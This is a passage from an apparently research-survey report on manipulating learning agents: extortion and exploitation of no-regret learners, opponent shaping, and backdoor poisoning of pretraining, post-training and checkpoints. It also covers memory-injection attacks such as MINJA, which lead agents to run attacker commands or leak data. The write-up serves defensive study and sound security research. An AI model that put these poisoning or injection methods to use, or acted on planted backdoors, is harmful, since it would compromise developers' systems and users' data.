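Subtracting the extortioner's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, from each chance of cooperating next gives changes of −2/13, −1/2, +7/26 and 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. In the same four kinds of round, the extortioner's gain above 1 minus three times the opponent's gain above 1 is −4, −13, +7 and 0, which is 26 times the changes. This difference in gains must therefore also average zero, which is the formula above.

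Suppose the opponent learns by making small changes that raise its own score. If it always defects, both players end up earning 1. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the opponent averages about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. Always cooperating is the best the opponent can do, and it gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. In simulations with a factor of 5, every learner that Press and Dyson tried came to always cooperate, earning 1.59 while the extortioner earned 3.94, but they did not prove that every such learner must do so.

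Related strategies let a player fix the opponent's score at any value between 1 and 3. By slowly changing that value in response to the opponent's behaviour, the player can reward any feature of that behaviour it chooses, and so train the opponent without altering the opponent's data or code.

People are harder to extort than the simulated learners. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) paired volunteers with extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored every human they played but earned less than the generous opponents, because people refused to cooperate fully even though refusing cost them money. A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners earned more than generous opponents when the games were long enough and the players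 knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortioners then averaged more than mutual cooperation pays. One plausible reason is that punishing a program that will never change its behaviour is pointless.

Extortion also fares badly in evolving populations, where successful strategies multiply. When two extortioners meet, each demands the larger share, and the only scores that satisfy both demands are 1 and 1. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies, which forgive defectors, dominate in all but the smallest populations. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be an outcome of evolution, though it can help cooperation emerge.

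This is a good reason not to expect extortion to take over a market of agents, but it gives little protection to any one agent. An attacker who targets a particular company's agent does not have to play against copies of itself, and may not care how well its strategy would do in the long run.

### Regret and swap regret

The learner in these examples only tries to improve its own score. Learning theorists usually ask for something stronger, which they measure by regret. After *T* rounds, regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

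$$\text{Regret} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t}\right)$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that action *i* would have brought in round *t*, and $i_t$ is the action the learner took. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than *T*, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It groups the rounds by the action the learner took and asks, for each group, whether a different action would have done better:

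$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t}\right)$$

where π replaces each action with another one or leaves it alone.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) works out how much a second player, the optimiser, can earn against such learners. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimiser would earn in a single game if it publicly committed to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and the learner then chose its best reply. This value is never less than the optimiser would earn in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

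Against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round, provided that the learner has no redundant actions. It can get no more than that if the payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret. But many popular algorithms, including Multiplicative Weights, EXP3 and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, are "mean-based", which means that they nearly always play whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Against these, the optimiser can earn far more than the Stackelberg value in some games.

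Deng and colleagues prove it with the game below. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff first, then the learner's. The 0.1 stands in for a payoff that they let shrink towards zero.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It cannot achieve this by committing to a strategy in advance, because a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time will play Mid. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages no more than 0 whatever the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

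Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner always plays the action with the best total so far:

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

In the second half, Mid is the best reply in every round, but it fell so far behind in the first half that it only catches up at the end. The learner instead plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each, for a total of about 900, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. As the 0.1 shrinks, the optimiser's average gain approaches 1 per round.

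The learner has no regret by the ordinary measure, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But its swap regret is about 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in every round in which the learner played Right. A learner without swap regret would have to switch from Right to Mid.

The optimiser's plan works because a mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on a short list of running totals. Anyone who knows the payoffs can track the same totals, and Deng and colleagues describe the attack as steering a point through the space of possible totals. They left open how to find the best route. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) have since studied how hard this is to compute. Computational hardness is weak protection,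 though, because an attacker needs only a profitable plan, not the best one.

### Agents trained to shape their opponents

In these proofs a mathematician designs the optimiser's plan. Research on opponent shaping trains an agent to find such plans for itself. The best-known early method is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, from 2018. An ordinary agent adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and treats the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

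$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$$

where Δθ₂ is the update the opponent is about to make, which depends partly on how the agent plays. When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. The method needs to know the opponent's learning rule, however, and looks only one update ahead. M-FOS, from 2022, removed both limits by treating the whole course of the opponent's learning as one long game and finding out by trial and error what paid off in it.

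*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the idea to language models. Both players were copies of an open model with two billion parameters, and each move was a single word or letter. The ordinary learner used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to update its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so the reward it learned from reflected several of its opponent's updates. Its input also included a running count of past outcomes, but not the opponent's parameters.

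| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner did worse than it would under extortion, which always leaves the victim a payoff of at least 1. It kept cooperating even though it earned only a tenth of what it would have earned by always defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the learner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of the rest. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a similar count of outcomes within each episode, it gained no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's result.

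A no-regret learner would not have lost like this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to regret, so such a learner must nearly always defect. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game with a value of 0, so the optimiser can't average more than 0 per round against such a learner in the long run. PPO as used here evidently lacked that protection. The matching pennies result is a little less striking than it looks, because the learner took much smaller training steps than the shaper in that game.

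Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, where two players do best by coordinating on a risky option, pairs of ordinary learners averaged a payoff of 1.30 each. With a shaper, each player earned 3.96.

An agent can also adapt during a conversation without training. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five open models play 30-round games against fixed extortionate and generous opponents. The two models trained mainly to follow instructions cooperated about equally with both, and one of them became more cooperative after a betrayal. Two of the three reasoning models told the opponents apart fairly well, but their games against extortioners tended to end in mutual defection. When Jung and colleagues reminded one of these models that the best move in a single round may not give the best total, it cooperated more steadily with generous opponents and still stopped cooperating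 with extortioners. The models in both studies had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current agents.

### Poisoning through a second agent's behaviour

An attacker may want a particular behaviour from the learner instead of a higher score. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked when one agent can force a chosen policy on another just through its own actions during training. In their simplest example, the attacker controls a peer that plays *a* or *b*. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for failing to match, and *r*, between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

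If the peer picks *a* or *b* at random with equal chances, guessing earns the victim 0.5 on average. No other behaviour by the peer makes guessing less attractive, so the attack works only if *r* is above 0.5. An attacker who could falsify rewards would raise *r* instead. In general, deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Particular cases can still be easy, and Mohammadi and colleagues found working attacks in several simulated tasks, including one where the victim managed a warehouse's stock and the attacker controlled customer demand. Attacks became harder as the attacker's influence over the peer shrank. If the victim learns from recorded interactions, the attacker doesn't need access to the training itself, because the peer only has to behave this way during the recording.

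In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) used the same channel to plant a backdoor. Developers often download ready-made opponents for a game-playing agent to train against. A malicious opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it makes a distinctive but legal series of moves, and if the victim responds the way the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while. The victim's ordinary training then credits that response with the reward that follows.

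Across three Atari games, two training algorithms and two network designs, the trigger later worked between 31% and 91% of the time when the opponent's chance of starting the series was set at 3%. Networks with a longer memory were easier to attack, presumably because they could connect a response with a reward that came later. In the case tested, further training against normal opponents cut the success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to spot during training, but in one version of Pong the victim's average score against a clean opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3, which a developer with a clean run for comparison might notice. The malicious opponent also needs extra code to track its rewards and switch between behaviours, so inspecting downloaded agents could help.

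### Two defences and their costs

One defence is to choose a learning rule that cannot be exploited. A learner without swap regret keeps the optimiser at or below the Stackelberg value in the long run, whatever the optimiser does, and a standard method builds such a learner from ordinary no-regret ones. A patient opponent can still get the Stackelberg value. The learner may also miss chances to cooperate, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner without regret avoids extortion but ends up earning 1, less than the 1.91 that the extorted learner earns.

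The standard construction is also impractical when there are many possible actions, because it keeps a separate learner for each one. That is feasible for three moves but not for an agent whose actions are paragraphs of text. Using the construction would mean restricting the agent to a short list of choices, such as a few price levels.

The other defence is to commit not to adapt. If the sales agent's prices don't respond to refusals, it learns nothing from a month of them. Commitment can also influence an opponent that is itself learning. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. With the factor of 3 above, a player who always defects gives up 0.91 per round and reduces the extortioner's payoff by 2.73. If 100 rounds persuade the extortioner to cooperate fairly, the player makes up the loss in 84 rounds with a payoff of 3 per round.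 But if the extortioner has also committed, or has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, leaving its strategy fixed, refusing only hurts both players.

A fixed policy also keeps its initial mistakes. In Deng and colleagues' game, a player who committed to Right would give the optimiser 2 in every round, more than twice what the mean-based learner gave it. An opponent can also keep probing a policy that never changes until it finds a weakness, a problem that also affects frozen guards and Go-playing programs.

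## Experiments that poison the training of language models

Evidence about poisoned pretraining comes from researchers who poison a language model on purpose and measure its behaviour afterwards, since neither the proofs about poisoned data nor the theory of small games covers pretraining. These researchers want to know how much poisoned data an attacker needs, and whether the effect survives the clean training that normally follows.

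Researchers first focused on whether backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when they saw a trigger, for example by writing code with security holes. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, which persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning, the result does not show how much poisoned text an outsider would have to place on the web.

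### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. Some of the smaller models received half or double that, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens.

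Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure the effect, they compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score for how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. A plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the learned response to the trigger.

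Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from checkpoints its developers had published. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Starting from an early, middle or late checkpoint made little difference. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes several successive updates and each batch provides only one.

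They also poisoned fine-tuning, using Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. To the results they fitted a formula for the attack success rate (ASR) with β poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well, but success in the runs themselves also depended only weakly on the amount of clean data. Likewise, in tests through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

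All three behaviours are simple. Souly and colleagues did not try to make an agent take a harmful action, and they list that as future work. They tested compliance with harmful requests only in fine-tuning, because a model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text anyway, so a backdoor of that kind would not show until after safety training. The models that learned to produce gibberish had no post-training.

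### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addresses both gaps. The researchers used the design of the open Qwen3 family to pretrain three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could then change the program at any time without altering the model again.

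The models then went through clean post-training in three stages:

1. Fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them about shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer.
2. Preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, in which people had marked the safer one.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks whose results a program can check.

The outcome was a command-line agent, which turns a user's request into shell commands.

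The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker must plant it somewhere the agent will read. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on the target organisation's machines, so the victim's request already contains it. The researchers let the agent answer each test prompt 32 times, and their main figure counts a prompt as a success if any of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The table gives this figure and the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three training runs.

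| Parameters | Natural path, any of 32 | Natural path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers chose the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who meets it once, the single-attempt figure is the relevant one. The gap between the two also shows that prompts differ. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of setting off the backdoor, the share that did so at least once would be

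$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

For the largest model, *p* is 0.509 and the formula gives almost 100%, but the measured rate was 92.7%, so about one prompt in fourteen never triggered it.

None of the three stages of post-training removed the backdoor. In the largest model, the single-attempt rate for the natural path was 48.7% after fine-tuning, 48.3% after preference training and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. The rate was only 3.8% straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the agent's chat format, so a check at that point would have missed most of the danger.

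The attack succeeded more often in larger models with both triggers, but results varied considerably between repeated runs. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 32-attempt success rate for the natural path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The poison did not affect ordinary performance. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Models trained without poison never issued the malicious command.

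The natural path looks far more dangerous than the rare string, but some of the difference may come from how well the malicious command suited the task. The researchers tested the natural path on requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is often reasonable. They tested the rare string on everyday shell tasks and rejected any that involved downloading or installing. The controls for the natural path were general shell questions, not the same set-up requests with a neutral path, so they are weak evidence of how precisely the trigger works.

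### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

All the agent figures so far come from poisoned documents that state a rule. They explain in ordinary prose, as a manual or a note to colleagues might, that the trigger calls for a certain command. The researchers compared these with poisoned documents that demonstrate the behaviour through invented conversations, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. An attacker cannot know which chat format the finished agent will use, so the conversations used many public formats but not the agent's own.

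Stating the rule worked much better than demonstrating it. In the largest model, the 32-attempt success rate for the natural path was 92.7% with the stated rule and 3.2% with the demonstrations. The single-attempt rates were 50.9% and 0.1%. For the rare string, the demonstrations had no measurable effect after post-training.

The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which later training conversations can overwrite, whereas a statement teaches something closer to a fact. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct the false statement. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, data filters will offer less protection, because they can search web text for chat transcripts, but one more false technical note is much harder to detect.

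### The doses in tokens

Souly and colleagues counted documents, while the agent experiments mostly set a share of the corpus. The documents also differed in length. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. The ones for the agents averaged about 200, since 50,000 of them made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens. Converting everything to tokens makes the doses comparable:

| Model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
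|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | Gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Works |
| 13 billion | Gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Works |
| 4 billion | Command, natural path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Command, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | Command, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Command, rare string | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

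The results for commands are 32-attempt rates after all post-training, each from a single run.

The 250 documents that failed against an agent held only an eighth as much text as those used by Souly and colleagues, and less than the 100 documents with which their own attack failed, so the failure does not refute their result. The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, because it used slightly more poisoned tokens than theirs. It produced a backdoor that fired at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. An amount of poison that reliably makes a raw model produce gibberish therefore had very little effect when the target behaviour was a specific command and the model had gone through three stages of clean training.

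It is not yet clear whether a larger corpus requires a larger dose to poison an agent. The researchers also gave 50,000 documents containing the rare string to the two smaller models, each trained on a smaller corpus suited to its size. The 32-attempt rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. The number of documents, their share of the corpus and the size of the model all fail to explain that order. Chance may well explain it, because even at the full dose three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

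Whether an attacker needs a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the training data matters greatly for frontier models. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens and a fixed amount is enough, 420,000 tokens of poison would be about 0.000003% of the corpus, and one person could write them. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to supply 15 billion tokens, or about 75 million documents of the length used against the agents. For simple behaviours, the evidence favours a fixed amount, at least up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, but nobody has shown the same for a harmful action that survives post-training.

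Attack success rose with model size among models trained on the same corpus with the same dose of poison. This suggests that larger models retain poison better, which would make frontier models more vulnerable if the trend continued. But the trend is based on only three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. Many developers also add a phase of training on high-quality data after pretraining, and its effect on such poison is unknown. Both sets of experiments put the poisoned documents directly into the corpus, so they do not show how many planted web pages would end up there.

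### Poison at successive stages of post-training

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied a pipeline in which different people may tamper with different stages. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the model answer over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

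Clean preference training then brought the success rate close to zero in all four models, with both methods that Sanderson and colleagues tried. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of answers. The second trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then applies reinforcement learning with PPO.

The picture changed when the attacker poisoned the preference data too. For the smallest Qwen3 model with DPO, the final success rates were:

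| Poisoned share of refusals | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does best by splitting it between the stages. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals do not mean equal numbers of poisoned examples, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples. The effect was larger with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the pairs behind the reward model did almost nothing on its own, but in the larger models the attack largely succeeded when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. Even the combined attack failed on the smallest model. A company that audits each stage separately could therefore find poisoning that looks harmless in each and miss the serious combined effect.

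Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but their three-stage test makes this less certain. They poisoned the fine-tuning of the Llama model, trained it with clean DPO, and then poisoned the reward model for PPO. The late poison did not revive the backdoor. The experiments do show that poison from fine-tuning makes later poison more effective if no clean preference training comes between them.

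*Malice in Agentland* reports three successful attacks on agents that learn from records of web browsing and tool use. An attacker could poison the fine-tuning data, supply a base model that already contained a backdoor, or tamper with the environment in which the developer collected the records. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%.

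### Why preference training removed only one of the backdoors

DPO almost eliminated the backdoor in the work of Sanderson and colleagues but barely changed the one in the command-line agents. The measure of success does not explain the difference, because the agents' single-attempt rate also hardly moved. The form of the poison does not explain it either, because the weak backdoor that the agents learned from demonstrations also survived DPO, going from 3.3% to 3.8% on the 32-attempt measure.

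The most likely reason is the relation between the preference data and the planted behaviour. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, DPO adjusts the model π to increase

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where π₀ is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β here is a constant that controls how far the model moves. The formula acts only on the prompts in the data and on whatever resembles them. Both teams took their pairs from the same public collection, in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. For Sanderson and colleagues, the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests, and the pairs taught it to decline them. A harmful request with a trigger attached is still mostly a harmful request, so the lesson carried over.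 The agents' backdoor concerned shell commands, which conversations about harmful topics do not touch.

Other results fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues taught their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. Training on 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. In an earlier pretraining study they describe, backdoors that produce gibberish survived post-training, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

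Training on the same subject may still not be enough to remove a backdoor. The agents' reinforcement learning consisted entirely of shell tasks, yet it barely weakened the backdoor. Presumably the trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never issued the malicious command and was never penalised for it.

Two other differences could have contributed. The agents' DPO was gentler, with a peak learning rate five times lower and a β of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which keeps a model closer to its starting point. Their backdoor also came from about 100 million tokens of pretraining text, while the one that DPO removed came from at most 180 fine-tuning examples. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would repeat the agents' DPO with the higher learning rate and lower β to see whether the backdoor weakens.

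Overlap is the least reassuring explanation for a developer, because clean training would then remove only the backdoors whose behaviour it happens to address, and an attacker could choose a behaviour it doesn't address.

### Poisoned checkpoints

An attacker who publishes a finished model controls all of its training, so they do not need to insert poisoned data into someone else's corpus. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such models for coding agents. When a trigger appeared, the model made a tool call chosen by the attacker, and the agent's software carried it out. They tested two open models, three coding tools and three kinds of harm: leaking data, tampering with it and making the system unusable. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

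Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues gave them a short round of reinforcement learning to recover the lost skill. This restored most or all of it without removing the backdoor. Some poisoned models then did better than the clean originals on standard tests, so a developer might well prefer them. The result is weak evidence about whether a defender's training would remove the backdoor, because the attacker ran this training and wanted to keep the backdoor intact.

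The attack worked only if the poisoned examples included written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger, so someone who reads the agent's reasoning might notice the attack.

Researchers at Microsoft published related work in the same month. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that an attacker can turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent without retraining it, by editing fewer than ten neurons, although frontier AI agents can find the edits. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). In February the company had also presented early research towards a scanner in *Detecting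 backdoored language models at scale*.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, planted a backdoor in an open model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, a digest of security news, reports that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely.

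*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at the security company AISLE poisoned language models using one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. In tests, the models inserted malicious code every time they changed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, but behaved normally on every other task. A company that tried such a model on its own software before adopting it would have seen nothing wrong. The damage could also spread to developers who use the model only to train another one.

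## Experiments on agents that keep learning in use

A developer who has checked the training data and the finished model knows how the agent behaves on the day of release. Many agents go on learning after that, and what an attack leaves behind depends on how they learn:

| How the agent learns | What persists | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| It updates its parameters from rewards | Small changes spread across the network | Return to a checkpoint from before the attack, which also discards everything honest learned since |
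| It saves memories and retrieves them later | Records of past tasks, which serve as examples for new ones | Delete the bad records, and any later records in which the agent imitated them |
| It writes skills or lessons for itself | Code or rules that it applies to other tasks | Delete the skill or rule and everything the agent derived from it |

People can read memories and skills, so in principle these are easier to clean than parameters, but harmful memories and skills are hard to find. *MemAudit* (2026), one of several recent attempts at such a clean-up, searches a memory after an attack by tracing which records caused a harmful output and looking for records that fit poorly with the rest.

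### Harmful memories from ordinary questions

The first well-known attack on agent memory was AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker writes malicious records directly into the memory, and the user's request must later contain a trigger for the agent to retrieve them. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected that outsiders seldom have such access. Their own attack, MINJA, requires only asking the agent questions and reading its answers, which any user can do.

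Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patient records, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation of why the data is now elsewhere. The agent uses the explanation in its reasoning, then saves the question and the reasoning to memory. The attacker asks again with a shorter explanation, which is enough to produce the same reasoning because the agent now retrieves its earlier answer as an example. After four or five rounds of shortening, the explanation is gone, and the memory holds a normal-looking question with harmful reasoning attached. When a real user asks about A, the agent retrieves that entry and follows its reasoning.

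Dong and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a harmful record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions led to the harmful reasoning. The second figure varied a good deal:

| Agent and target | Harmful records stored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patient identity | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
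| Online shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, either model | 100% | 68.9% |

The attacker's access is realistic if all users share one memory, which Dong and colleagues argue is common. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker must first take over an account. The tests also used tiny memories, which started with four records or none, and mixed the attack questions, usually 15, with only 30 to 50 ordinary ones. When the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the patient identity task but stayed above 80% on the medication and shopping tasks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) likewise describes the original tests as largely idealised.

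*MEMSAD* (2026) repeated both attacks on a memory of 1,000 entries. The larger memory diluted MINJA by a factor of 4.6, but the agent still retrieved AgentPoison's records every time, because the attacker had optimised the trigger for retrieval. In *MemPoison* (2026), which also optimises a trigger, the agent retrieved a single bad record more than 95% of the time, even among 7,000 good ones. A large memory therefore gives some protection, but very little if the attacker can influence the victim's wording.

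An agent can retrieve a bad record without acting on it. In the *MEMSAD* tests, GPT-4o-mini took the action the AgentPoison attack was designed to trigger in 20% of cases when it answered in text and 48% when it could use tools. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect 68%.

Screening the questions worked poorly. With an instruction written for the hospital attack, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack questions about patient identity but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a general instruction, it flagged 53 of the shopping questions, but also 34 of 50 harmless questions about patients.

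### Experiences that are correct but mislead

MINJA puts a falsehood into memory, which a careful auditor could in principle find. Other attacks use only true experiences. For example, a customer-service agent might handle a run of refunds from one country where the law requires a manager's approval, record them all accurately, and then write itself a rule that every refund needs approval.

*OEP* gives three reasons why this attack works on agents. They examine outside instructions more strictly than rules they have worked out themselves. They see only a few recent cases and overestimate how widely the lesson applies. They also give great weight to severe consequences, so an attacker can make the rule override ordinary considerations by describing a terrible penalty for breaking it. A later paper on skill poisoning reports that the attack succeeded more than half the time.

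*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* describes a related attack, SkillPoison, which strips successful experiences of the conditions under which they succeeded. The agent then writes a skill that does harm outside its proper context. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), the attacker spreads the material over several tasks that are harmless individually but cause harm when the agent combines them.

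Checking records one at a time is therefore a weak defence. The damage is also harder to undo, because deleting the experiences leaves the rule in place. The attacker must be able to give the agent tasks, which is easy if the agent is a public service and much harder if it works only for its owner's staff.

### Skills that spread by imitation

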